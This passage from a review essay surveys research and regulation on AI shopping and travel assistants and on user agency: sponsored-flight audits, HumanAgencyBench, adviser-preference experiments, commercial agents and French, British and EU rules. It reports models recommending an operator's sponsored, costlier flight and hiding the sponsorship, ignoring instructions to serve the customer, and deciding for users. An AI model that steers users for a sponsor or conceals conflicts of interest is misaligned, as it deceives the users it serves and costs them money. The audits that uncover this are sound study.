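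The models also did not reliably follow instructions in the user's favour. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, though many still recommended it at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend it, often doing so more than 90% of the time. An operator that wants an honest assistant would have to test whether its instruction works.

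*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81% by model. When the user's prompt included a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the average fell to 1.0% for the ten models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

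That is a large effect for one sentence, and it fits the earlier finding that a fair description of every option makes readers harder to steer. The sentence may work partly because the test has only two flights, and their only obvious difference is price. In a table of hotels, the assistant would still decide which hotels and which columns to include.

### Sponsored on the page and sponsored by the operator

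These results appear to conflict with the ACES findings. Agents in ACES were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" tag, yet most models in the flight test recommended a sponsored flight at twice the price. The most likely explanation is that the two tests present sponsorship in different contexts. On a shop's page, the tag describes a listing, and an agent asked to choose well for a shopper may reasonably infer that somebody paid for the listing's prominence. In the flight test, the sponsorship comes with the operator's instructions, and the model is working for the company that collects the commission.

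Developers train models to give an operator's instructions special weight so that businesses can set up an assistant for their own purposes. A model that gives little weight to advertising on other companies' pages can therefore still promote its own operator's advertisers. The traveller might be better off sending her own AI agent to the booking site than using the site's assistant, even if both run on the same model.

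The two studies also differ in the choices the agents faced. The ACES agents chose among eight products with modest changes in price, while the flight assistants recommended one of two options with a large price gap. A cleaner test would keep the products the same and change only whom the agent works for. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma make this change in a second study. That study's title refers to "role-induced sponsorship bias", which this explanation would predict.

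### Does the assistant leave important decisions to the user?

An assistant with no sponsor can still take over a decision its user should make. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how far assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape the future through their actions. The benchmark tests six behaviours, each with 500 messages written by a language model playing a user. The table gives the average score of 25 models.

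| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd preference, such as a fondness for palindromes, that costs them something | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
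| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity into 500 clusters, and took the most central message from each. In the decision test, the user says he will act on whatever the assistant answers. In early trials the models consistently left such decisions to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress.

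Another model, OpenAI's o3, acts as judge. It reads the message, the reply and a list of faults specific to the behaviour being tested, each with a fixed deduction from a starting score of 10. On the learning test, a reply loses 7 points for giving away the final answer, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. A reply with all three faults would reach −6, which counts as zero. On the decision test, the judge deducts points in the same way to score how far the reply leaves the decision with the user.

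The typical reply to a life decision expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving big decisions to the user, averaging 59.5%, followed by Google's at 42.5%, Meta's at 30.3%, OpenAI's at 26.1% and xAI's at 17.8%. Models from one company could differ just as much, as OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 only 3.5%. Anthropic's models also scored highest over all six behaviours, but they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, meaning they were the most likely to talk someone out of an eccentric preference.

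These scores depend on a view about what supports agency, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The view is that people shouldn't rely on assistants for consequential decisions after a single message. But a user who asks for a recommendation and gets one, with reasons, can still reject it. Someone could reasonably think that an adviser who never commits to an answer respects her wishes less, because she asked for a clear answer. The test also concerns decisions like quitting a job, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent should pick a hotel. The score for clarifying questions is more relevant to that choice, and the newest models in the study did much better on it, with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 all above 60%.

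### Using a model as the judge

The judge, o3, was also one of the models under test, so the researchers had three other models score the first 20 assistants. The rankings hardly changed. On the decision test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed at 0.927, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because the models might still make the same mistakes, the researchers also had 468 people assess 900 replies. o3 agreed with the average human score more closely (0.583) than one person typically agreed with the average of the others (0.320). The low figure for people also shows how little they agree about what supports agency.

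Small technical choices can distort results more than a biased judge can. Maier and colleagues made two mistakes in early versions of the flight test, which they rebuilt from its published description, and either would have made the assistants look trustworthy. The first version limited the judge's output to 64 tokens (roughly, word fragments). The judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. In another version, the judge could see the assistant's private reasoning, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners". It therefore marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user, and the measured concealment rate was 3% instead of about 96%.

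### What users would do with the recommendation

An audit measures what an assistant recommends, not what people book. If an assistant recommends the more expensive flight in 83% of conversations and a third of travellers accept, about 28% of travellers overpay. If nearly everyone accepts, the figure is close to 83%. The flight test used simulated travellers, so it can't show which figure is more realistic. Salvi and colleagues found that people often chose the books a model promoted, but those people weren't paying double for them.

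*HumanAgencyBench* has the same limitation. It shows that GPT-4.1 usually tells a stressed user what to do, but not whether real users would obey, argue or ask a friend. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of how such behaviours affect people. They also note that each test is a single exchange, whereas people who rely on an assistant's advice usually return to it many times.

### How quickly the results date

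Audit results also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the products it selected most often in the ACES shop changed, and it favoured the top row instead of the bottom. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, well below the 71% they calculated from the original study. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. On the social boundaries test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

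The general patterns may last longer than the specific numbers. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the ACES team, later presented a poster that includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have also since been overtaken. They again reported that position effects differ between models, that sponsored tags reduce a product's chance of being chosen, and that the shop's own endorsement greatly increases it.

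Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside evaluators publish a profile of how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and tags, and update it with every release. Frequent updates would be essential because models can favour different products. In Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had different favourite products in 33 of 121 categories. In those categories, a user who switched from one model to the other would get a different first recommendation even if the products had not changed.

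## What people say they want from an adviser

*HumanAgencyBench* gives higher scores to assistants that leave major life decisions to the user, but users may want something else. Researchers can survey people about what they want in general. They can also run vignette experiments, in which they describe a situation, randomly vary a detail such as whether someone asked for help, and record how people say they would react.

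### Options from an AI, a recommendation from an expert

Wiesenfeld and Nov, in *Autonomy or Guidance*, used scenarios about health and finance to study how much guidance people want. People preferred an AI to give only information about the options ("complete agency") and a human expert to add a recommendation ("guided agency"). They consistently rejected designs that restricted their freedom to choose. A traveller with the same preferences would want a chatbot to list three Lisbon hotels with their prices and noise levels, and a travel agent to recommend one as well.

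*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six earlier experiments, with 3,867 participants in total, on what people think of an expert who doesn't make a recommendation. In the first, 196 people imagined asking their doctor which of two medical procedures to choose. The doctor mentioned the risks of both, then either recommended one or said the choice was the patient's to make.

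| Average rating out of 7 | Doctor leaves the choice to the patient | Doctor recommends a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4.04 | 4.58 |
| Competent | 4.68 | 5.08 |
| Would return to or recommend | 3.76 | 4.33 |
| Ethical | 5.08 | 5.15 |

People also found advisers who recommended a retirement plan or a way to approach a work presentation more helpful than those who didn't. In another experiment, participants compared descriptions of two doctors, and 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation, while about a third preferred the one who didn't.

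One problem with leaving people to decide is that they may get little help. In the fifth experiment, some advisers also talked through similar cases and what earlier patients or clients had chosen. Advisers who did this without recommending anything scored 5.25 for helpfulness, about the same as those who only made a recommendation (5.07). Advisers who did both scored 5.63, and those who did neither scored 4.31.

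About 92% of the people who got a recommendation in that experiment said they would follow it. They were therefore asking for the kind of advice that influences them most, which is safe only if the adviser acts in their interest.

Doctors did not foresee how patients would react. Of 127 doctors, 49% expected patients to find a doctor more helpful for withholding an opinion. Financial advisers predicted their clients' reactions better. In a small group of 38, 89% expected a recommendation to seem more helpful.

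### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The doctor whom Kassirer and colleagues call paternalistic only gives an opinion, and the patient still chooses. Wiesenfeld and Nov call this guided agency, so both papers find that people want it from human experts. Kassirer and colleagues didn't test an AI adviser.

They suggest that patients take a missing recommendation as a sign that the doctor is incompetent or unwilling to help. People may not make that inference about an AI if they don't expect it to have an opinion worth hearing. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same advice from a doctor and from an AI they consider equally expert, with and without a recommendation.

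Beliefs about competence seem to affect which adviser people want. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an AI of comparable competence and would pay more for the human. They preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent, or when the client would have to reveal something embarrassing, such as debts from frivolous spending. A preference for bare facts from an AI could therefore weaken as people come to see AI as more competent.

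It could also weaken because a friendlier voice makes people more willing to follow an assistant's advice, even if the advice is no better. A blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research in which people were much more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's. Making the AI seem human nearly eliminated the difference.

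Some of the preference for human experts may come from how they write. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people ranked three pieces of financial advice written in the style of an expert, an AI and an online community. The expert style came first for 47.4%, the community style for 29.1% and the AI style for 23.5%. The expert style did just as well among people who saw no source labels.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the three versions of each piece of advice had the same facts, figures and recommendation. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the community version drew informally on experience. So the AI version's tone, which seems closest to "just the facts", was not popular, although every version made a recommendation.

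### Easy choices and hard ones

The first five experiments by Kassirer and colleagues told people to imagine a very difficult decision. In the sixth, 805 people chose between two real raffles, one with quick prizes and one with a larger prize that took two weeks to arrive. A fictitious raffle expert either recommended one at random or told them to choose whichever they were more comfortable with. Participants then decided how much to pay the expert, up to 10 cents.

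Overall, people didn't value experts more for making a recommendation, but the effect depended on how difficult they had found the choice before hearing the advice. The average difficulty rating was 3.45 on a seven-point scale. According to the fitted model, people who rated the difficulty two points above average paid an expert who made a recommendation about 0.5 cents more than one who didn't, while people who rated it two points below average paid about 0.7 cents less.

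This dependence on difficulty was only just statistically significant. The researchers also measured difficulty instead of assigning it at random, so people who found the choice hard may have differed in other ways. Still, in the only one of the six experiments with real prizes, participants showed no general wish for a recommendation. There was also no sign that they judged the recommendation differently once they knew what they had won, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings to show whether advice was good.

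### Giving up the final say for a better result

People might also accept less control in exchange for a better outcome. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested this by asking people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. In the investing experiments, each adviser offered an estimated return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave the user the final say or invested the money automatically. In a dating experiment, each adviser offered a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

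The table shows how far their answers moved towards the algorithm when it offered a better result or the final say.

| Experiment | Better result | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, hypothetical | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investing £1 of real money | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Dating, hypothetical | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

Results for the human expert were similar. People showed no clear overall preference for humans over algorithms in the investing experiments and only a slight one in dating. (The paper's abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.)

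The table doesn't show how much profit people would generally give up for control, because the answers depend on what the researchers offered. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%. If the choice had been between 11% and 10%, the final say might have mattered more to participants than the profit. With only £1 to invest, they also had little reason to insist on approving the decision. And the scenarios stated which option would give the better result, whereas a traveller can't know in advance that an agent will find her a better hotel than she would.

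Hotel prices are as easy to compare as investment returns, but whether a room suits someone is partly a matter of taste, as is choosing whom to date. A traveller might therefore let an agent find the lowest price for a particular room but still want to choose the room.

### Help that nobody asked for

People can want advice without wanting it unasked. In Harari and Amir (2025), *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They imagined either asking for help or receiving a message offering it, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. They then rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves as competent, and how willing they would be to accept the help.

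| Helper | Threat, help requested | Threat, help not requested | Willingness, help requested | Willingness, help not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 6.24 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 5.43 | 4.91 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for, and the difference was much larger when the helper was a colleague (Cohen's *d* of about 0.8) than when it was ChatGPT (about 0.2). They found ChatGPT more threatening than a colleague only when they had asked for the help, perhaps because colleagues can return the favour.

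In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an assistant built into PowerPoint. The assistant either waited for a request, offered help in a message that began "Hey, let me help you with this" and asked whether to proceed, or delivered a draft presentation without asking. With that wording, the offer (2.93) was about as threatening as the finished draft (2.84), and both were more threatening than requested help (2.47).

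These experiments may exaggerate how much less willing people are to accept help when the assistant offers it first. Anyone who imagines asking for help has already imagined wanting it, so their greater willingness to accept it is partly built into the scenario. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help, but both answers came from the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked the pop-up for another reason could have rated it poorly on both.

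What people want also depends on the task. Harari and Amir chose a presentation as the task because it shows how competent a worker is. A hotel suggestion from an app needn't make anyone feel incompetent, and most of Xie and Qi's interviewees wanted software to comment on their feeds without being asked.

In Kassirer and colleagues' fourth experiment, patients who hadn't asked their doctor what to do still rated a doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.90) than one who didn't (4.29). These patients were already consulting the doctor, however, while Harari and Amir's workers were doing their own work. Users may therefore welcome an unrequested recommendation in a conversation they started, even if they don't want an assistant to start conversations unprompted.

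### Advice on purchases, but not at the checkout

Consumer surveys from 2026 suggest that people want AI to help them shop but not to handle payment. In a survey of 1,000 online shoppers by PayPal and the e-commerce company Commerce, 63% were interested in trying an agentic shopping tool, but only 4% wanted AI assistance at the checkout (AdNews, *Australian shoppers want agentic AI*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) describes a similar preference. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) reports European research in which most people weren't ready to give an agent control of their money.

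Tarre (2026), in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*, suggests, based on the Australian results, that shoppers may still want to make the final decision themselves. That may be true, but choosing and paying are separate steps. A shopper could let an agent choose her hotel and then pay for it herself, or do the reverse. She may also not want help with paying because it takes a few seconds, while comparing hotels can take an evening. Only about one in five of the Australians already used AI tools for online shopping, so most were judging something they hadn't tried.

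The same people can seem trusting or wary depending on how a survey question is worded. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers an Accenture survey in which 74% reportedly trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. Only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The second question is about a specific risk, so it is a more useful guide to delegation. Companies that sell payment systems or AI services have an interest in these results, so small differences between their surveys mean little.

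### Why answers and behaviour differ

Many people use AI for advice despite saying they don't trust it. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports a Gallup survey in which 79% of people had confidence in financial advisers and fewer than 30% trusted AI for financial guidance. Yet MIT Sloan (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked AI for financial advice. People can distrust AI and still use it because asking a chatbot about a pension takes little effort and doesn't commit them to the answer.

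In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise the division. Most (81%) made changes, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested adjustment.

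Multiplying the three figures (0.81 × 0.95 × 0.5) gives about 0.38. This is close to the actual result, in which the difference between people's final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. If one recommendation had put 70% into shares and the other 30%, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. So people who would say they want only information from an AI may still act on its recommendation, though they keep much of their own plan.

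Preferences can also conflict with behaviour in the other direction. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), 77.9% of users said they would rather have the app provide an activity than choose one themselves. But the group that used the app more autonomously completed a median of 19 activities, compared with 7 in the guided group. If the groups reflect how people chose to use the app, the keener users may have explored more. Even so, most of them said they wanted the app to choose, so their stated preference did not predict who would choose more for themselves.

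One reason for such gaps is that a hypothetical choice takes no effort. Someone who wants complete control over an imagined hotel booking may want it less after reading thirty listings. People may also find their preferences hard to put into words. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent predicted their choices better from their past choices than from their instructions.

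Past choices are not always a better guide than stated preferences, as the chip-eating guest showed. Stated preferences also matter because people can refuse to use an assistant they dislike. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compared AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations and concluded that assistance can improve people's welfare only if it takes a form they will adopt. Vignettes are suited to studying people's first reaction to an assistant, but they can't show whether the traveller would keep overriding an agent after five good bookings, or whether she would sleep better in the hotel she chose herself.

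### Which decisions people keep

Preferences also depend on the stakes and on whether a person has to act on the advice. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* finds that people favour human advice when they have to act on it, but not when they only judge it as bystanders. People asked to rate sample answers from a travel chatbot could therefore seem more willing to rely on it than they would be if they had a booking to make.

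People don't always want to decide for themselves when the stakes are high, however. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, some people with Parkinson's disease left the dosage of their medicine to their doctor. They wanted a larger part in decisions about treatments that could severely affect their quality of life. Some would delegate only to a doctor they had come to trust.

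These patients seem to have divided decisions by the kind of knowledge they required. A doctor knows more about doses, but only the patient knows which side effects she could live with. Similarly, an assistant can check the cancellation terms of 600 hotels, but the traveller knows whether she would give up a quiet street for a river view.

People who know little about a subject have the most trouble using information without a recommendation, and they may also get worse advice when they ask for it. In the research on financial advice that MIT Sloan describes, prompts from more financially literate people and from those with experience of AI led to higher simulated wealth. Men's prompts tended to produce more aggressive investment recommendations than women's. An assistant that relies on the user to ask the right question will serve novices worst, whether or not it makes a recommendation.

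## Assistants on the market and what regulators ask of them

Many of the people in those surveys were judging something they had never used, but that is changing quickly. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. The companies' descriptions of these products show what they meant to build, but not whether users end up with better or more varied choices.

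### A page of suggestions once a day

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, first to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. Pulse does research while the user is busy and shows her the results each day as cards, which she can skim or open. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, the research draws on her chats, her feedback and any apps she connects, such as a calendar. The cards that OpenAI staff showed Platformer's reporter at a briefing covered Halloween costumes, sights for an upcoming trip to Arizona, and restaurant dishes for a pescatarian.

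When OpenAI launched Pulse, company executive Fidji Simo argued in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chat leaves too much to users, who have to give specific instructions and know what the software can do. Xie and Qi's interviewees had much the same trouble with search boxes. But their RED-REC interface changed nothing until people picked a direction, whereas Pulse chooses the topics first and the user corrects it afterwards.

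Pulse also differs from an ordinary feed because it delivers only one set of cards a day, like the host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example filling the bowl of chips once and not refilling it. This limits how far impulse can prolong a session, but OpenAI could lift the limit at any time, and Platformer still described Pulse as a new feed to scroll.

Simo writes that users "will always stay in control". They do control the topics, and they can check this fairly easily, since someone who asks for more concerts will soon see whether concerts appear. But they can't see the cards Pulse left out. That hardly matters for Halloween costumes, but it matters more for another of Simo's examples, in which Pulse helped her discover new treatments for a health condition, because a patient would want to know which treatments were omitted and why.

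At launch, Pulse mostly offered suggestions and reminders, so someone who liked a restaurant still had to decide whether to go. Later agents can carry out more of a task for the user.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain on 24 November. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that Muse's daily users rose from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November. To mark the British launch, a Meta director, Nick Baughan, said his own Muse had shopped for "a very specific jumper" at a discount and bought his wife earrings from Vinted, a second-hand site. These are different kinds of delegation, because he apparently knew which jumper he wanted and needed the agent to find it cheaply, while choosing earrings depends much more on taste. His account doesn't make clear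 how much of that choice he left to the agent.

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes them as persistent agents, each with its own virtual computer. A persistent agent can keep working on a task between conversations, as Maes wanted her agents to do in 1997. Dots became available in Britain on 2 December to adults who pay for ChatGPT's Plus or Pro plan.

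How much such an agent does without asking depends partly on its settings. In a statement on Muse, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) advises people to look for settings that control when an agent needs their approval, and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. It adds that they can start with the most limited mode. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent, released in 2025, asked for permission before consequential steps such as purchases.

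Approval gives people less control than it may seem to. Suppose the traveller's agent finds a hotel in Lisbon for €138 a night and asks whether to book it. The agent won't spend her money until she agrees, but it hasn't shown her any alternatives, so the proposal works much like a preselected option. She would have more say if she picked one of five hotels and the agent then booked it without asking again.

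Agents also can't recommend offers from sites they can't access. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) cites a report by The Register that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots. An agent might therefore choose honestly among the sellers it can access and still miss the best offer. The user couldn't tell unless the agent listed the sites it couldn't search.

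An agent's maker may also own some of the services it searches. Colville counts 29 Google products around the company's assistant, including flight and hotel search, and 18 around Microsoft's Copilot. If Google's agent finds the traveller a room through Google's hotel search, it may have chosen that search because it is good or because Google owns it, and she can't tell which from one booking.

### What the companies promise about advertising

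None of this requires a sponsor, but most of these companies have a reason to want sponsors. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. According to The Media Leader, advertisers are unsure how agents will take in marketing material. Colville, who helped write a report on agents for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, predicts that a dominant agent might favour partners and advertisers and charge merchants excessive commissions. Colville bases this on the companies' incentives and doesn't present a test of whether any current agent does so.

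In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also said that the Plus and Pro plans would carry no advertisements. If that policy still holds, it covers the British subscribers who can use Dots. In February, Anthropic announced that its assistant Claude would carry no advertising, including product placements in its answers.

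OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements separate from answers protects users more than its labels do. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels had little effect, and arguing for sponsored books influenced people far more than placing them first. A labelled advertisement below a neutral answer steers people only by placement, so the promise rules out the stronger form of steering if OpenAI keeps it. Outsiders can check whether it does only by comparing many answers with and without an advertiser involved.

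Commissions can create a similar conflict without any advertisement. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee for each sale and that the fee would not influence which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, it would consider, among other factors, whether each had enabled the built-in checkout. The shopper still gets the product she wanted, but perhaps from a different seller. Convenience is a fair reason to prefer merchants with the built-in checkout, but those merchants also pay OpenAI a fee on each sale.

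Two longer documents set out how models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It also tells agents to stay within a scope the user has agreed to, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop for approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions it would not make itself. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

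OpenAI said in its advertising announcement that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion. Both companies thus reject the measure that Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows to be misleading, but neither commitment includes an alternative.

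The rules are also hardest to apply when the agenda is someone else's. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, the company running the booking service told the model to favour certain airlines, so a ban on the model having its own agenda doesn't settle what it should do. Anthropic's constitution goes further. It lets such companies restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn Claude against its users. Claude Opus 4.5 nevertheless hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship in that test. Anthropic released that model two months before it published the constitution, so the result is a poor test of the final text. It is still a good reason to judge assistants by audits and to treat the documents as statements of intent.

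### France looks at who controls the shortlist

Competition authorities have also begun to examine this power. France's regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026 and heard from about 40 companies and institutions. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France, though people there could already get product recommendations in a chat.

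The Autorité de la concurrence points out in *AI agents*, an English summary, that one answer from an agent can replace visits to many websites. Whoever writes the agent's rules then decides which sellers people see and how many. If those rules are unclear or biased, or if advertising and partnerships affect the answers, the agent's maker gains power to steer demand. AI agents accounted for less than 5% of traffic to shopping sites at the time, but the Autorité thinks their share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

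These are risks, and the Autorité does not claim to have found an agent steering anyone. It did run its own experiment, in which it put several hundred questions to AI agents, according to its press slides, *Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d’intelligence artificielle* (2026). PPC Land reports some of the results for the two agents the Autorité tested, ChatGPT and Gemini.

ChatGPT put links to its sources in the text of its answers, while Gemini returned plain text and recorded its sources only in accompanying data. That data is part of Google's developer interface, so users of the Gemini app may see something different. Links make it much easier for a reader to check a claim about a quiet street.

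In the same experiment, ChatGPT typically searched the web four times per answer. Gemini averaged 2.8 searches when the simulated shopper was discovering products and more than six when completing a purchase, so it searched least at the stage that determines the shortlist. A search can return many products, so the number of searches is only a rough guide to how many options an agent considered.

ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which the Autorité says is why French users got a higher proportion of English-language sources. Even without anyone paying for it, this could tilt a shortlist towards hotels that English-speaking guests write about, just as the chatbots in Zac and Gal's experiment led shoppers to well-known brands.

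The Autorité recommends applying existing law before writing new rules. It asks competition authorities to monitor the main parameters agents use to select, rank or recommend services, and consumer authorities to make sure people can compare offers and make informed choices. It also wants public experts to run technical tests on agents. This last request may matter most for steering, because tests with controlled instructions have detected steering that satisfaction ratings missed.

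The Autorité also recommends measures to keep the market open. It wants users to be able to choose agents other than the one built into their phone or office software, and to switch agents without losing much. At present, an agent is hard to leave because a new one would lack the history that makes the old one useful. An assistant that has learned over two years that the traveller sleeps badly near traffic has an advantage over a rival that would still have to learn it.

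Colville similarly argues that competition restrains bad behaviour, because people who are treated poorly can switch to a competitor. This works for faults they can see, such as slow answers or a clumsy app. But people who don't notice steering, like most of Salvi and colleagues' readers, have no particular reason to switch. Portability would help much more if someone also published which agents steer.

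### What British regulators expect before launch

British regulators have concentrated on how companies treat the people who use their agents. The law firm TLT reports that in March 2026 the CMA published guidance on consumer law for businesses that use AI agents, along with a wider policy paper. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, the policy paper warns that an agent could be designed, or could learn, to nudge consumers towards choices that benefit the business. Learned nudging is harder to police, because software trained to increase sales may start playing down cheaper hotels with no written instruction for a regulator to find.

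The CMA works on these products through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which it forms with the regulators for financial services, personal data and communications. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. According to a report on the statement, quoted by KBY Technologies, an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". This means a company is still responsible if its agent makes a bad booking.

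On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor and the Minister for AI, to describe this work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

KBY Technologies compared two published accounts of the letter and found the same expectations in both. Firms must assess risks and meet their legal duties before launch. The risks include fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations, decisions or information. Users must remain in control and understand the risks specific to agents. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with an agent's supplier still have their own duties to customers who use the agent.

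"Misleading recommendations" is the item closest to steering, but it may not cover much of it. The models in the book and flight experiments relied on emphasis and omission and made few or no false statements. British consumer law also covers the omission of key information, so a missing price should be easy to challenge. Flat descriptions of four good hotels would be much harder to challenge, because each sentence might be true and reasonable on its own.

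In its statement on Muse, eight days after the letter, the CMA applies the general rules to one product. Meta must present the agent in a way that matches how it works and tell people what may happen if they give it more access or autonomy. Users must be able to control it easily and know what their settings do. Read strictly, that last requirement would rule out placebo controls like the ones Vaccaro and colleagues tested.

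After several weeks of talks with the CMA, Meta changed Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA says it will review how the agent works in practice and has asked users to report their experiences. Users will probably report wrong purchases and confusing terms, but they are unlikely to report much steering, for the same reason that steering doesn't make customers switch.

All of this treats everyone as a shopper, but Loosemore points out that agents will also deal with public services on people's behalf, where mistakes can be more serious and harder to put right. Overlooking a benefit that a user is entitled to, for example, harms her far more than overlooking a hotel. Loosemore wants the British government to set its own rules before companies' habits become the norm.

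### A feed without a profile

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give users of each recommender system at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language and, where there are several options, let people switch between them easily.

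The Act lets companies decide what the alternative looks like. It can be a newest-first feed or a list of what is popular in the user's country, but neither is user-navigated exploration. Someone who turns off profiling on a video app still gets suggestions, though they are the same ones shown to other people in her area.

A Dutch case shows how a company can offer a feed without profiling and still discourage its use. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but the apps went back to the profiled version when people closed and reopened them. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep a user's choice in place.

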